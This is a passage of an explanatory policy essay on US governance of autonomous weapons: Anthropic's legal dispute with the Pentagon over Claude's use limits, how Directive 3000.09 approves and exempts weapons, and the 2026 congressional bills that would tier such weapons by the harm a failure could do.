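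Michael objected that a commander cannot depend on Anthropic's software if the company might withhold or change it. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. Michael also said that Anthropic had suggested officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits, which would be unworkable in combat if his account is right.

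Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two procurement laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no hearing beforehand. She struck down the designation under one of the laws, which covers sabotage by an adversary, and blocked both the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' business with Anthropic. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

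On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so that it fails, and that the majority thought good intentions made no difference. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms.

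The judges also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's power over Claude. Lin found that the company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The appeals court pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into each new version, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Both can be true, because Anthropic could not have interrupted an operation but could have made the next version less willing to help with one. The Pentagon would have had to find this out by testing.

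Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree. Until a court decides otherwise, the designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's order protects Anthropic's other federal business.

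### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names directing autonomous weapons as a red line, but the contract permits "all lawful purposes". It bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 has no general requirement of human control, so the clause may exclude very little. OpenAI says the contract locks in the rules in force when it signed. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that it appears not to.

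OpenAI's technical limits probably matter more than the clause. The company runs its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and staff, and does not install them on drones or other devices, so a drone whose link is jammed cannot use them. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets before launch or direct drones whose links work, and preventing this would depend on OpenAI's safety software. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates".

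Google's contract reportedly states that its AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight. It also gives Google no right to veto lawful military decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. The Jerusalem Post noted that Reuters could not verify the press report describing these terms. After an ethics review, Google did withdraw from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

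By the end of August, the Pentagon had added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

### How far a supplier's refusal reaches

A company that refuses certain work keeps its models and engineers out of it and can delay it. Axios reported in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) that the Pentagon was still using Claude in late April, two months after the ban. The delay is short if competitors will sell a similar product, as they did here.

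Contract terms are also weak while they are in effect. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its limits, so it relied on the Pentagon's good faith. A company that keeps its models on its own servers has more control, but the customer has more reason to fear being cut off during an operation.

Most of the six example weapons do not need a large language model like Claude. The ship's gun and the anti-radar munition are older than these models, and a homing drone needs only a small image-recognition program. Large language models are more useful in a target-recommendation system or in software that directs many drones. Anthropic's published restriction on autonomous warfare would not clearly cover a system that only recommends targets to people.

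Trump and Hegseth objected that a private company should not decide how the country fights. That is a good argument against letting a supplier veto particular operations, but a company that declines to sell something leaves the army free to buy it elsewhere. Punishing the refusal affects more than one contract. Anthropic told the courts that the designation could cost it billions of dollars, and a smaller company might not survive that. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation.

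Only a law could apply the same limit to every supplier and to weapons the military builds itself. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that senators proposed such a law in June, in a draft defence bill that would forbid lethal force by AI or autonomous systems "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill's wording is close to the Pentagon's standard and looser than the term Anthropic refused to give up.

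## Which weapons need senior approval under current US policy

Until Congress passes such a law, the main American check on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before the military develops them, and three to approve them again before fielding, but it does not ban any weapon. Weapons that don't need this approval go through the ordinary process for buying arms. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), includes a flow chart to help programme offices work out which route their weapons must take.

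### Does the directive apply?

A reviewer first has to decide whether the directive covers the proposed system. The directive excludes mines, cyber tools, software that only recommends targets, unarmed drones, unexploded ordnance, unguided shells, and munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example with a laser or a wire.

Some of these exclusions are easy to justify, since an unguided shell does not select targets. The policy excludes cyber tools because other policies already govern them. When the 2023 text came out, Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft-identification experiments, ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for review. He told reporters that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

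The next question is whether the weapon is autonomous. One autonomous mode is enough, so a homing drone counts if it starts choosing its own targets when jamming cuts its link. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version, stated this explicitly for weapons on uncrewed craft, but the 2023 version only implies it.

### The four exemptions

Four classes of weapon skip the senior review. The directive does not give reasons, but they are fairly easy to work out.

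1. **Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.** A person has picked the target. Without this exemption, senior officials would also have to review nearly every guided missile the military buys.

2. **Operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle, by attacking objects.** The attack they are stopping must be "time-critical" or big enough to saturate the defences. Such attacks leave no time to approve each shot, and people may die if the defence fails. The ship's gun belongs here.

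3. **Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels by attacking objects.** The Pentagon wants to send robot boats and drones into dangerous places, where they would be easy to destroy or capture if they could not defend themselves.

4. **Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.** An example is a system that jams radars. If it jams the wrong one, the damage usually ends when the jamming does.

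The third exemption was new in 2023 and is the hardest to defend. Unlike the second, it does not require the attack to be urgent or overwhelming, and the vehicles it protects have no one on board. Suppose a robot patrol boat carries a gun that fires on any small craft that comes within 500 metres, while a sailor watches from a ship over the horizon. A small craft is a materiel target even with six people in it, so the gun could be exempt even though it may kill them to protect an uncrewed boat.

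The 2023 text also widened the second exemption to include "networked" defence, in which the launcher may be some distance from what it protects. This arrangement suits modern air defence, but an operator far from the base may know less about what else is in the sky.

An exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, so the same weapon can be exempt in one role and not in another. The group of interceptors among the six example weapons is exempt when it defends a base against a wave of drones, but it seems to need senior approval when it protects infantry on foot, because a platoon is neither an installation nor a platform. Under the directive, commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon outside its exempt role without specific approval. A ship's crew could not, for instance, let the gun select people on a pier as targets without that approval.

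The anti-radar munition and the drone that searches for people would both need the full review. Neither fits any of the exemptions, because nobody can supervise them after launch. The drone is also excluded because every exemption for a lethal autonomous weapon is limited to materiel targets.

### Who decides and who signs

The service that wants the weapon first decides whether the weapon is exempt. Under the directive, the under secretary for acquisition must ensure that the Pentagon's buying rules require a written record of any exemption, before development and again before fielding. A service that is unsure can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group for advice but does not have to.

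If the weapon is not exempt, three officials must approve it before formal development:

- the under secretary of defense for policy
- the under secretary of defense for research and engineering
- the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff

Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment signs in place of the research under secretary, and the other two officials sign again. In 2012 a single under secretary covered both research and buying, but CSIS pointed out before the revision that this post no longer existed. All three signatures are required, so any one of these officials can stop a weapon.

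Formal development begins fairly late, at a decision point called Milestone B in major programmes and after a preliminary design review in others. A laboratory can therefore research an autonomous weapon and build early prototypes before any of the three officials has reviewed it. The definition of fielding is stricter and covers any weapon the military makes available for operations, even a prototype, so a service cannot avoid the second review by calling a weapon's use in war a demonstration.

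The working group supports the officials in both reviews but has no vote. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief AI officer, the director of operational testing, and the Joint Staff. All are government employees or serving members of the military, so the group has no independent experts.

### What the officials must verify

The officials work through one list before development and a second before fielding. The table puts related items side by side.

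| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow this |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish its attacks within the intended limits, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
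| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risk to them | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises the chance and consequences of failure | The protections are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
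| Training and controls | No separate item | Crews have adequate training, can read the weapon's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| AI principles, if the weapon uses AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's principles | The use of AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review mostly covers design and plans, which makes sense because there is no weapon to test yet. The second covers what testers and trainers have demonstrated.

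Only the first list has a separate item for the risk to bystanders. The second list covers that risk indirectly, through the legal review and through tests that must reflect the consequences of an unintended attack. This gap is odd, because a reviewer who approved a design because it seemed likely to spare civilians would presumably want to know whether the test results supported that judgment.

Neither list contains a number. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and it leaves the officials to decide what is acceptable.

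### A tiered system that does not measure harm

In practice, the directive already sorts weapons into risk tiers. It does not cover mines, cyber tools or recommendation software. Semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defensive weapons and non-lethal weapons must go through the directive's testing and a legal review, but not senior approval. Other autonomous weapons need the same testing and legal review, plus the two senior reviews.

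Whether a weapon needs senior approval depends on whether a person selects the target, whether a person supervises the weapon, whether the target is an object, whether the weapon is defending something, and whether it can kill. It does not depend directly on how many people a mistake might harm. For example, a small munition that searches an empty stretch of desert for radar trucks needs two senior reviews, while a guided bomb that can bring down an apartment block needs none if an operator chooses the building.

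A new weapon like the Patriot, intended to defend a base against missiles, would be exempt from senior approval today, despite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The exemption is based on the assumption that a supervisor makes such a weapon safe enough for ordinary approval.

Still, the directive's criteria have a practical advantage over a measure of harm. A programme office can say at the start whether an operator will select the targets, but not how often the weapon will hit the wrong thing, because the weapon has not been built. Any scheme based on expected harm has to deal with that missing information.

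### Waivers and reports to Congress

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need and sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts.

The 2012 version had tighter rules on waivers. It listed the three reviewers who could request one with "and", where the 2023 text uses "or". It also stated that a waiver could not remove the legal review, a limit the 2023 text drops.

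Under the second change, a weapon with a waiver should still go through tests and a legal review, but the senior officials no longer have to check the results before troops receive it. The waiver does not remove the 2023 directive's general testing rules or its separate requirement for a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. This duty also applies to any directive that replaces the current one. Section 1066 of the 2025 act already required reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires those reports to cover legal reviews too. The 2024 act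 requires notice within 30 days of any change to the directive.

The waiver notices must be unclassified, though they may have a classified annex. An unclassified notice is not necessarily public, so outsiders may not hear of a waiver unless a committee or the Pentagon releases the notice. A bigger gap is that none of these duties clearly covers a service's decision that its weapon is exempt, which is a much easier way to avoid the review than asking the deputy secretary for a waiver.

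### How often the Pentagon has used the review

As of 2019, seven years after the first version of the policy took effect, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that perhaps no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or that officials had waived the review for any that did.

There are at least two other possible explanations. The services may have been generous in exempting their own weapons, or programme managers may have avoided autonomy because they did not want the trouble of a review. An article in Lawfare supports the second explanation, reporting that some Pentagon leaders took the review for a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade" against autonomous weapons. If managers dropped reckless ideas, the review was working even though no one used it, but if they dropped good ideas or relabelled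 weapons to avoid it, it was doing harm or having no effect.

The record since 2019 is less clear. Breaking Defense reported that by early 2023 the Pentagon's statements on the subject had become more ambiguous. Over several months that year, reporters asked whether the department had approved any autonomous weapon under the new text, and officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

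The Pentagon was by then planning to buy thousands of cheap drones under a programme called Replicator. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, suggested that the programme could force decisions on lethal autonomous weapons. It may have done so, but there seems to be no public list of weapons that have passed the review, failed it or received a waiver, so the 2019 figure of zero can't be taken as the current record. Congress may know more from the reports it now receives.

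### Changes in 2025 and 2026

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon suspended the directive in 2025 or 2026, or that it replaced the 2023 text after President Trump ordered an update in June. The Pentagon could have issued a new version without making it public, since the law requires it to tell only the committees.

The White House memorandum tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a senior review that takes months could look like one. But the same policy calls for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct, and the updated directive must be consistent with all of it. The senior review already places accountability with the military chain of command and not with external regulators, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s national security AI memo gets right and leaves unresolved* notes that the memorandum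 does the same for AI.

Horowitz told NOTUS that the prospect of an update was not especially worrying, because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. That argument is more reassuring for weapons that might hit the troops who use them than for weapons whose mistakes would harm civilians far from any American unit.

The Pentagon can also change how much the directive matters without editing it. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. In November he issued a memo meant to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons are supervised, attack only objects and defend bases or ships, so they would be exempt from senior review anyway. That makes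 the ordinary process more important, because it is the only approval they get.

The Pentagon's budget request for the year would also cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. That office sets standards for realistic testing and sits on the working group. If it can no longer do this work, the three officials may still give every required approval, but based on much weaker evidence.

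In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on the military's AI projects. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, wrote that officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The surveyed projects included weapons for target recognition. The officials' acknowledgment weakens the argument that exempt weapons are safe because the directive's general requirements still apply to them. It does not show that anyone bypassed a senior review, and some of the projects may have been exempt or at too early a stage to need one.

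### Do the exemptions and waivers empty the rule?

Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 revision of the directive for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. A critic could go further and argue that a weapon reaches senior review only if the service that wants it agrees to send it there. Each service decides for itself whether its weapon is exempt, the directive does not define urgent need, and the public cannot find out what the officials have approved.

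The Department of Defense says that all weapons go through extensive testing and oversight, and that the senior review adds "something more" for autonomous weapons that are not exempt. In an article for War on the Rocks, Horowitz argued that human judgment matters most when people authorise force before a weapon is deployed, and that even conventional weapons lack continuous supervision. If he is right, reviewing the design and the crew's training is a reasonable way to secure control.

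A clear procedure also helps developers. A company that knows what officials will ask can include a way to stop the weapon in the original design, when adding it costs least. Klare (2023) thought the revision seemed designed to make fielding easier by clarifying the review, and meant this partly as a warning. But officials may also review more weapons if developers understand the process than if managers avoid it because they think it is a ban.

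Requiring the policy under secretary's signature adds a diplomatic judgment that engineers and test pilots would probably not supply. Gallego warned that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or local civilians so that the host country would close its bases to American forces. A weapon might pass every technical test and still be a bad thing to station in Japan or Poland. Someone has to weigh that risk, and the office that wants the weapon is not well placed to do so.

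The critics have a stronger case against the exemptions than against the waivers. An exemption requires only a record that may never be seen outside the Pentagon, while a waiver requires a request to the Pentagon's second-highest official and, since the 2026 act, an explanation to Congress. The prospect of needing three senior signatures may plausibly deter careless proposals, but the public evidence for this is a count of zero from 2019, which is equally consistent with an ineffective rule.

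Congress could find out which view is closer to the truth without amending the directive. It could request every written exemption decision since 2023 and have someone outside the military services check a sample, starting with weapons that defend uncrewed boats and semi-autonomous drones that new software could make autonomous. It could also ask how many proposals the three officials refused or sent back. If they have never refused one, and the sample includes weapons that should have gone to them, the critics would have a strong case.

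## Sorting weapons by the harm a failure could do: the US bills of 2026

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target and whether anyone supervises the attack. On June 8, 2026, the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill that would also sort them by the harm a failure could do. Within days the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of it into its draft of the yearly defence bill, the NDAA. Other senators proposed different safeguards, and the House Armed Services Committee wrote its own provision. None of these proposals had become law by December 9.

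### Level 1 and Level 2

Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would require the defense secretary to assign each autonomous weapon the bill covers to one of two levels. A Level 1 weapon poses "little to no risk to human life or safety" if it fails to act as designed, while a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high risk.

Both definitions classify a weapon by the harm it could do if it failed, so being reliable does not lower its level. This helps reviewers, who can often judge what a failure could do before anyone has measured how often the weapon fails. But it probably also puts almost every weapon with a warhead in Level 2, because a warhead that goes to the wrong place can kill someone. Level 1 might contain little more than systems that jam radars or catch small drones in nets. A munition that hunts radar trucks in a desert would be in the same level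 as a swarm that hunts soldiers in a city, unless the Pentagon considered where each would be used. The definitions neither require nor forbid this.

The definitions leave out harm from a weapon that works as designed. If a crew sets an anti-radar munition to attack a signal that fishing boats also use, and the munition sinks a fishing boat, it has not malfunctioned. A drone that searches for people with rifles and kills a farmer carrying one has not malfunctioned either.

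Software has its own two levels, whose definitions do not mention deaths. An "artificial intelligence capability" belongs in Level 2 if it uses personal or health data protected by federal privacy rules, or if its failure would severely affect the military's ability to carry out the software's mission. A target-recommendation system would probably qualify because a breakdown would stop its work, and an appointment scheduler at a military hospital probably would too because it uses health data. But the failure test measures only harm to the mission, and wrongly including one school on a list of a thousand valid targets would barely affect the mission.

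### One review for both levels

The Coons–Reed bill places no extra requirements on Level 2 weapons compared with Level 1, so the distinction between the two levels has no practical effect. Each weapon must pass one review before prototyping or formal development and another before fielding. The clause requiring these reviews applies to "any" autonomous weapon or AI capability and does not mention levels.

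In the development review, the under secretary for research and engineering goes through nearly the same list as the directive: human judgment, limits on time and area, risks to bystanders, failure and tampering, test plans and a preliminary legal review. In the fielding review, the same official consults the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and again checks human judgment, compliance with the law and protections against failure. Someone must also monitor the weapon's surroundings, data and use for changes that could make it fail.

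The only duty that depends on a level is the privacy assessment for Level 2 software. The software needs one even if it contains no personal data and is in Level 2 only because a mission depends on it.

An autonomous radar jammer and a drone that searches for people would therefore go to the same official, who would work through the same list. Today the jammer is exempt from senior review because it uses non-lethal force against objects, but the bill has no such exemption. The bill would add work for one of the least dangerous classes of weapon without adding any for the most dangerous.

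The bill's supporters could answer that reviewers can be stricter with dangerous weapons without the levels. Test plans must meet a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended attack, so a reviewer could demand far more evidence for the drone than for the jammer. The secretary could also attach extra duties to Level 2 by regulation, and Congress could ask how many weapons are in each level. But officials would have to choose to do these things, and the directive already has the same language on testing.

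The bill would change the current system more through who signs and what is exempt than through its levels.

| Point | Directive 3000.09 | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the development review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Approval for development | Three senior officials | The research under secretary |
| Approval for fielding | Three senior officials | The research under secretary, after consulting the vice chairman |
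| Supervised defence against urgent or mass attacks | Exempt if it attacks objects and protects a staffed base or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle | Exempt if it attacks objects, whatever it protects |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | Exempt | Not exempt |
| What officials can waive | The senior review | The updated legal review |

Moving the development review earlier, to prototyping, is an improvement because designers can still change a weapon cheaply at that stage. Replacing three signatures with one is harder to defend. The research under secretary's main job is to bring new technology into the military, and approval would no longer be required from the under secretary for policy, who can weigh how allies would react to a weapon on their soil.

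### The exceptions and the waiver

The Coons–Reed bill exempts supervised weapons that attack objects in order to stop urgent or overwhelming attacks, and supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It also exempts mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms and non-lethal cyber tools.

These exemptions go further than the directive's. Under the directive, an exempt weapon skips senior approval but still needs testing and a legal review. Under the bill, it would be exempt from the levels, both reviews, and the separate testing rules, which apply only to systems that the bill's general policy covers. The directive's rules would still apply as long as the Pentagon kept them.

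A system like Patriot would be exempt when it defends against incoming missiles. The Pentagon would therefore never have to assign it a level based on the harm a failure could do, even though Patriot's errors killed three allied airmen in 2003.

Another exception covers "systems that are not weapon systems". Read literally, it exempts software that only recommends targets, and so cancels most of the bill's rules on software. But the bill never defines an AI capability, so without the exception the research under secretary might have to verify that even unrelated software, such as a payroll program, leaves commanders enough judgment over the use of force. The heading of the review clause refers to "supporting" capabilities, which suggests that the drafters meant the review to cover software that supports weapons. If Congress does not clarify the exception, the Pentagon will decide whether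 targeting software needs a review.

The waiver is also badly drafted. The research under secretary may "temporarily" waive the updated legal review "for longer than one year" if the military is deploying the weapon in response to a real conflict or for a compelling national interest. The phrase may be a mistake for "no longer than one year", but as written the clause sets no maximum. The under secretary, an engineering official, could therefore postpone the updated review during a war, when the weapon is most likely to kill someone. The preliminary legal review and the Pentagon's own rules on legal review would still apply, but lawyers write the preliminary review before testers know how the finished weapon behaves.

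### Unsupervised weapons that are safer than supervised ones

The bill requires personnel to "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon that the military has deployed. On the natural reading, the military could not use a weapon that nobody can watch after launch. The last exception allows it on three conditions:

1. The secretary has completed the bill's review of the weapon.
2. The secretary has found the weapon safer and more reliable for its intended use than alternatives that have passed the same review and have continuous human supervision.
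3. The secretary has notified the congressional defence committees of the intended use, and none of them has objected within 30 days.

A good argument for the exception is that requiring supervision will cause more deaths if a supervised drone hits the wrong vehicle twice as often as an unsupervised one. Unlike the directive, the exception also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to remove the supervisor.

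But the bill does not specify for whom the weapon must be safer. An unsupervised drone may be safer for its crew, who can stay well behind the front, but more dangerous for villagers. It is also unclear whether the exception applies if no supervised alternative has passed review. The secretary could argue that the new weapon qualifies by default, while a committee could argue that it cannot qualify because no comparison is possible. The clause would work better if it named civilian harm as the measure and required tests of both weapons in the same conditions.

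Once the exception applies, the weapon is exempt from the bill's monitoring and review requirements, including any later renewal of its approval. The weapons with the least supervision would therefore also be monitored and reviewed the least after fielding.

The 30-day period gives Congress a chance to ask questions, since any one of four committees (Armed Services and Appropriations in each chamber) could object. But it is doubtful that an objection could block the weapon. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber cannot overturn an executive decision without a bill that passes both chambers and goes to the president. An objection from a single committee has the same legal problem. A defense secretary might still respect the objection, because these committees write the Pentagon's budget and policy laws.

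### What the Coons–Reed bill prohibits

The Pentagon could not use autonomy or AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon unless another statute allows it. It also could not use them to track or target people in the United States without a warrant, except in activities that other law permits. It could not apply lethal force through autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". These prohibitions would apply even to the exempt weapons.

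The nuclear ban covers the decision to launch but not software that warns of an incoming attack, recommends a response or picks the targets. A president with ten minutes to decide could therefore still be relying almost entirely on that software's output. The committee's text widened the ban to include a decision to detonate a nuclear weapon but did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association.

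The ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment is much weaker than it sounds. The bill uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" both to name its two danger levels and to describe what people must do, but it never explains the second use. The Pentagon already treats "appropriate" as flexible, so it could approve a weapon with no human role after launch and still claim to comply.

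### What the Senate committee changed

The committee's defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), repeats both pairs of levels word for word in its Section 1647. It also keeps the policy of maximising the use of autonomy and AI. But it calls for "appropriate human oversight" instead of the "continuous and rigorous human oversight" that Coons and Reed wanted.

In exchange, the committee added a requirement from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that this means being able to supervise the weapon, intervene or stop it, ensure that its use is lawful, and understand the setting in which it operates. The committee also wants weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A review board could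 use these records to learn what an operator knew before an attack.

This is more concrete than anything in the directive about the operator's role, but it has two large qualifications. The Pentagon must meet the detailed requirements only "to the maximum extent practicable", and operators need to be able to supervise a weapon only "when appropriate given system design". The maker of an anti-radar munition could argue that supervision is not appropriate because the munition was designed without a radio link.

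Section 1647 defines its two levels by how dangerous a failure would be, without specifying what a person must do about that danger. The definitions therefore do not support Just Security's description of each level as having a corresponding level of required human judgment.

A separate provision, Section 1653, would require the secretary to issue regulations that keep every use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command. This mostly restates what US officials already accept.

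### The House provision

The House Armed Services Committee chose to make the Pentagon rewrite its own directive, through a provision from Representative Sara Jacobs. The provision was section 1513 in an early print and is apparently section 1524 in Just Security's list. The new directive would have to address human responsibility, intervention, testing, training, risk mitigation and the tracing of decisions. It would also have to sort AI systems into categories and clarify the constraints and permitted uses for each.

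This covers more than the Senate text. It includes semi-autonomous weapons, such as the drone that homes in on a vehicle its operator chose, and AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Target-recommendation software therefore could not be exempted on the grounds that it is not a weapon.

The wider coverage matters because so much targeting now runs through such software. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn declaration from June 2026, quoted by Just Security, that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in the Maven Smart System to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the Iran war. That averages about one target every three minutes, a pace that none of the proposals would limit. The figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because staff work on many at once.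 A rule limited to weapons would not cover most of the decisions that led to those strikes.

The House provision's main weakness is that the Pentagon would define the categories and decide what each requires. It could produce a good scheme or copy the existing exemptions under new names. The Senate text fixes two categories in law but attaches almost no requirements to them. A better law would keep the House provision's coverage and write at least one extra duty for the dangerous category into the statute.

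### Other ways to set the bar

Senators Elissa Slotkin, Adam Schiff and Gillibrand each proposed a mechanism that does not depend on sorting weapons into levels.

Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would forbid lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment and supervision. The secretary could waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators doing similar work. Of all the bills, this one comes closest to giving reviewers a number to check.

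Comparing a weapon with people is sensible, but the result depends heavily on the test conditions. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Suppose a later version reached 90 percent in clear weather and stayed at 30 percent in snow, while people scored 84 percent in both. If 95 percent of the tests took place in clear weather, the software would average 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 30 = 87 percent, beating the analysts overall despite being wrong seven times out of ten in snow. The choice of people matters too, since software can more easily beat soldiers twenty hours into a firefight than rested analysts with good images. A fair rule would require the weapon to match people in each condition in which commanders may use it.

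The Senate committee adopted Slotkin's prohibitions without the waiver, a version Just Security considers stronger. It is stronger on paper, but a ban that depends on the meaning of "appropriate" hardly needs a waiver. Removing the waiver also removed the comparison with human error.

Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would make one named commander legally answerable for each attack, or for a whole "class of engagements". The bill covers semi-autonomous as well as autonomous weapons, so it would seem to apply to an ordinary guided missile regardless of which software suggested the target.

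After the school strike in Minab, such a rule might have given investigators a clear place to start. Just Security cites reporting that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. An officer who knows in advance that they are named as accountable for a strike has a reason to take such warnings seriously. The phrase "class of engagements" may be a loophole, though. One general could be the accountable commander for every drone search along a hundred kilometres of front and know nothing about any of them. That general would then be blamed for a mistake they had no real chance to prevent.

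Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would send uncertain or unusual outputs to people for additional review. This sorts individual decisions instead of whole weapons, and it can save a lot of time. In the earlier illustration, software made 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 were wrong. Reviewing each recommendation for 20 seconds took 5.6 hours and left 70 errors, while reviewing each for five minutes took 83 hours and left 20.

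Now suppose the software marks 200 recommendations as doubtful, and 60 of the 100 errors are among them. Staff spend five minutes on each doubtful case and 20 seconds on each of the others. They miss 12 errors in the doubtful group and 28 in the rest, so 40 remain after about 21 hours of work. Dividing staff time this way works well if most of the errors are in the doubtful group. If only 20 are, 60 errors remain after the same amount of work.

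Old data can cause this problem. If a database still lists a school as part of a naval base, a program that relies on it has no basis for marking the building as doubtful. Gillibrand's mechanism would help with blurred images and unfamiliar objects, but much less with outdated records.

### The outcome in Congress

The House committee approved its defence bill by 44 votes to 12 on June 4, according to MeriTalk, and the Senate committee approved its own by 18 to 9 the following week, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Both bills were huge, so the votes are weak evidence of support for rules on autonomous weapons. The Senate committee's Republican majority accepted the Coons–Reed language into its starting draft, as the Arms Control Association reported, and this is stronger evidence. The full House had passed its version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House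 and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

On December 8 the House Armed Services Committee released a version of the FY2027 NDAA that *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) calls final. *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026) reports that the House and Senate each released a version that day, so the text may still change.

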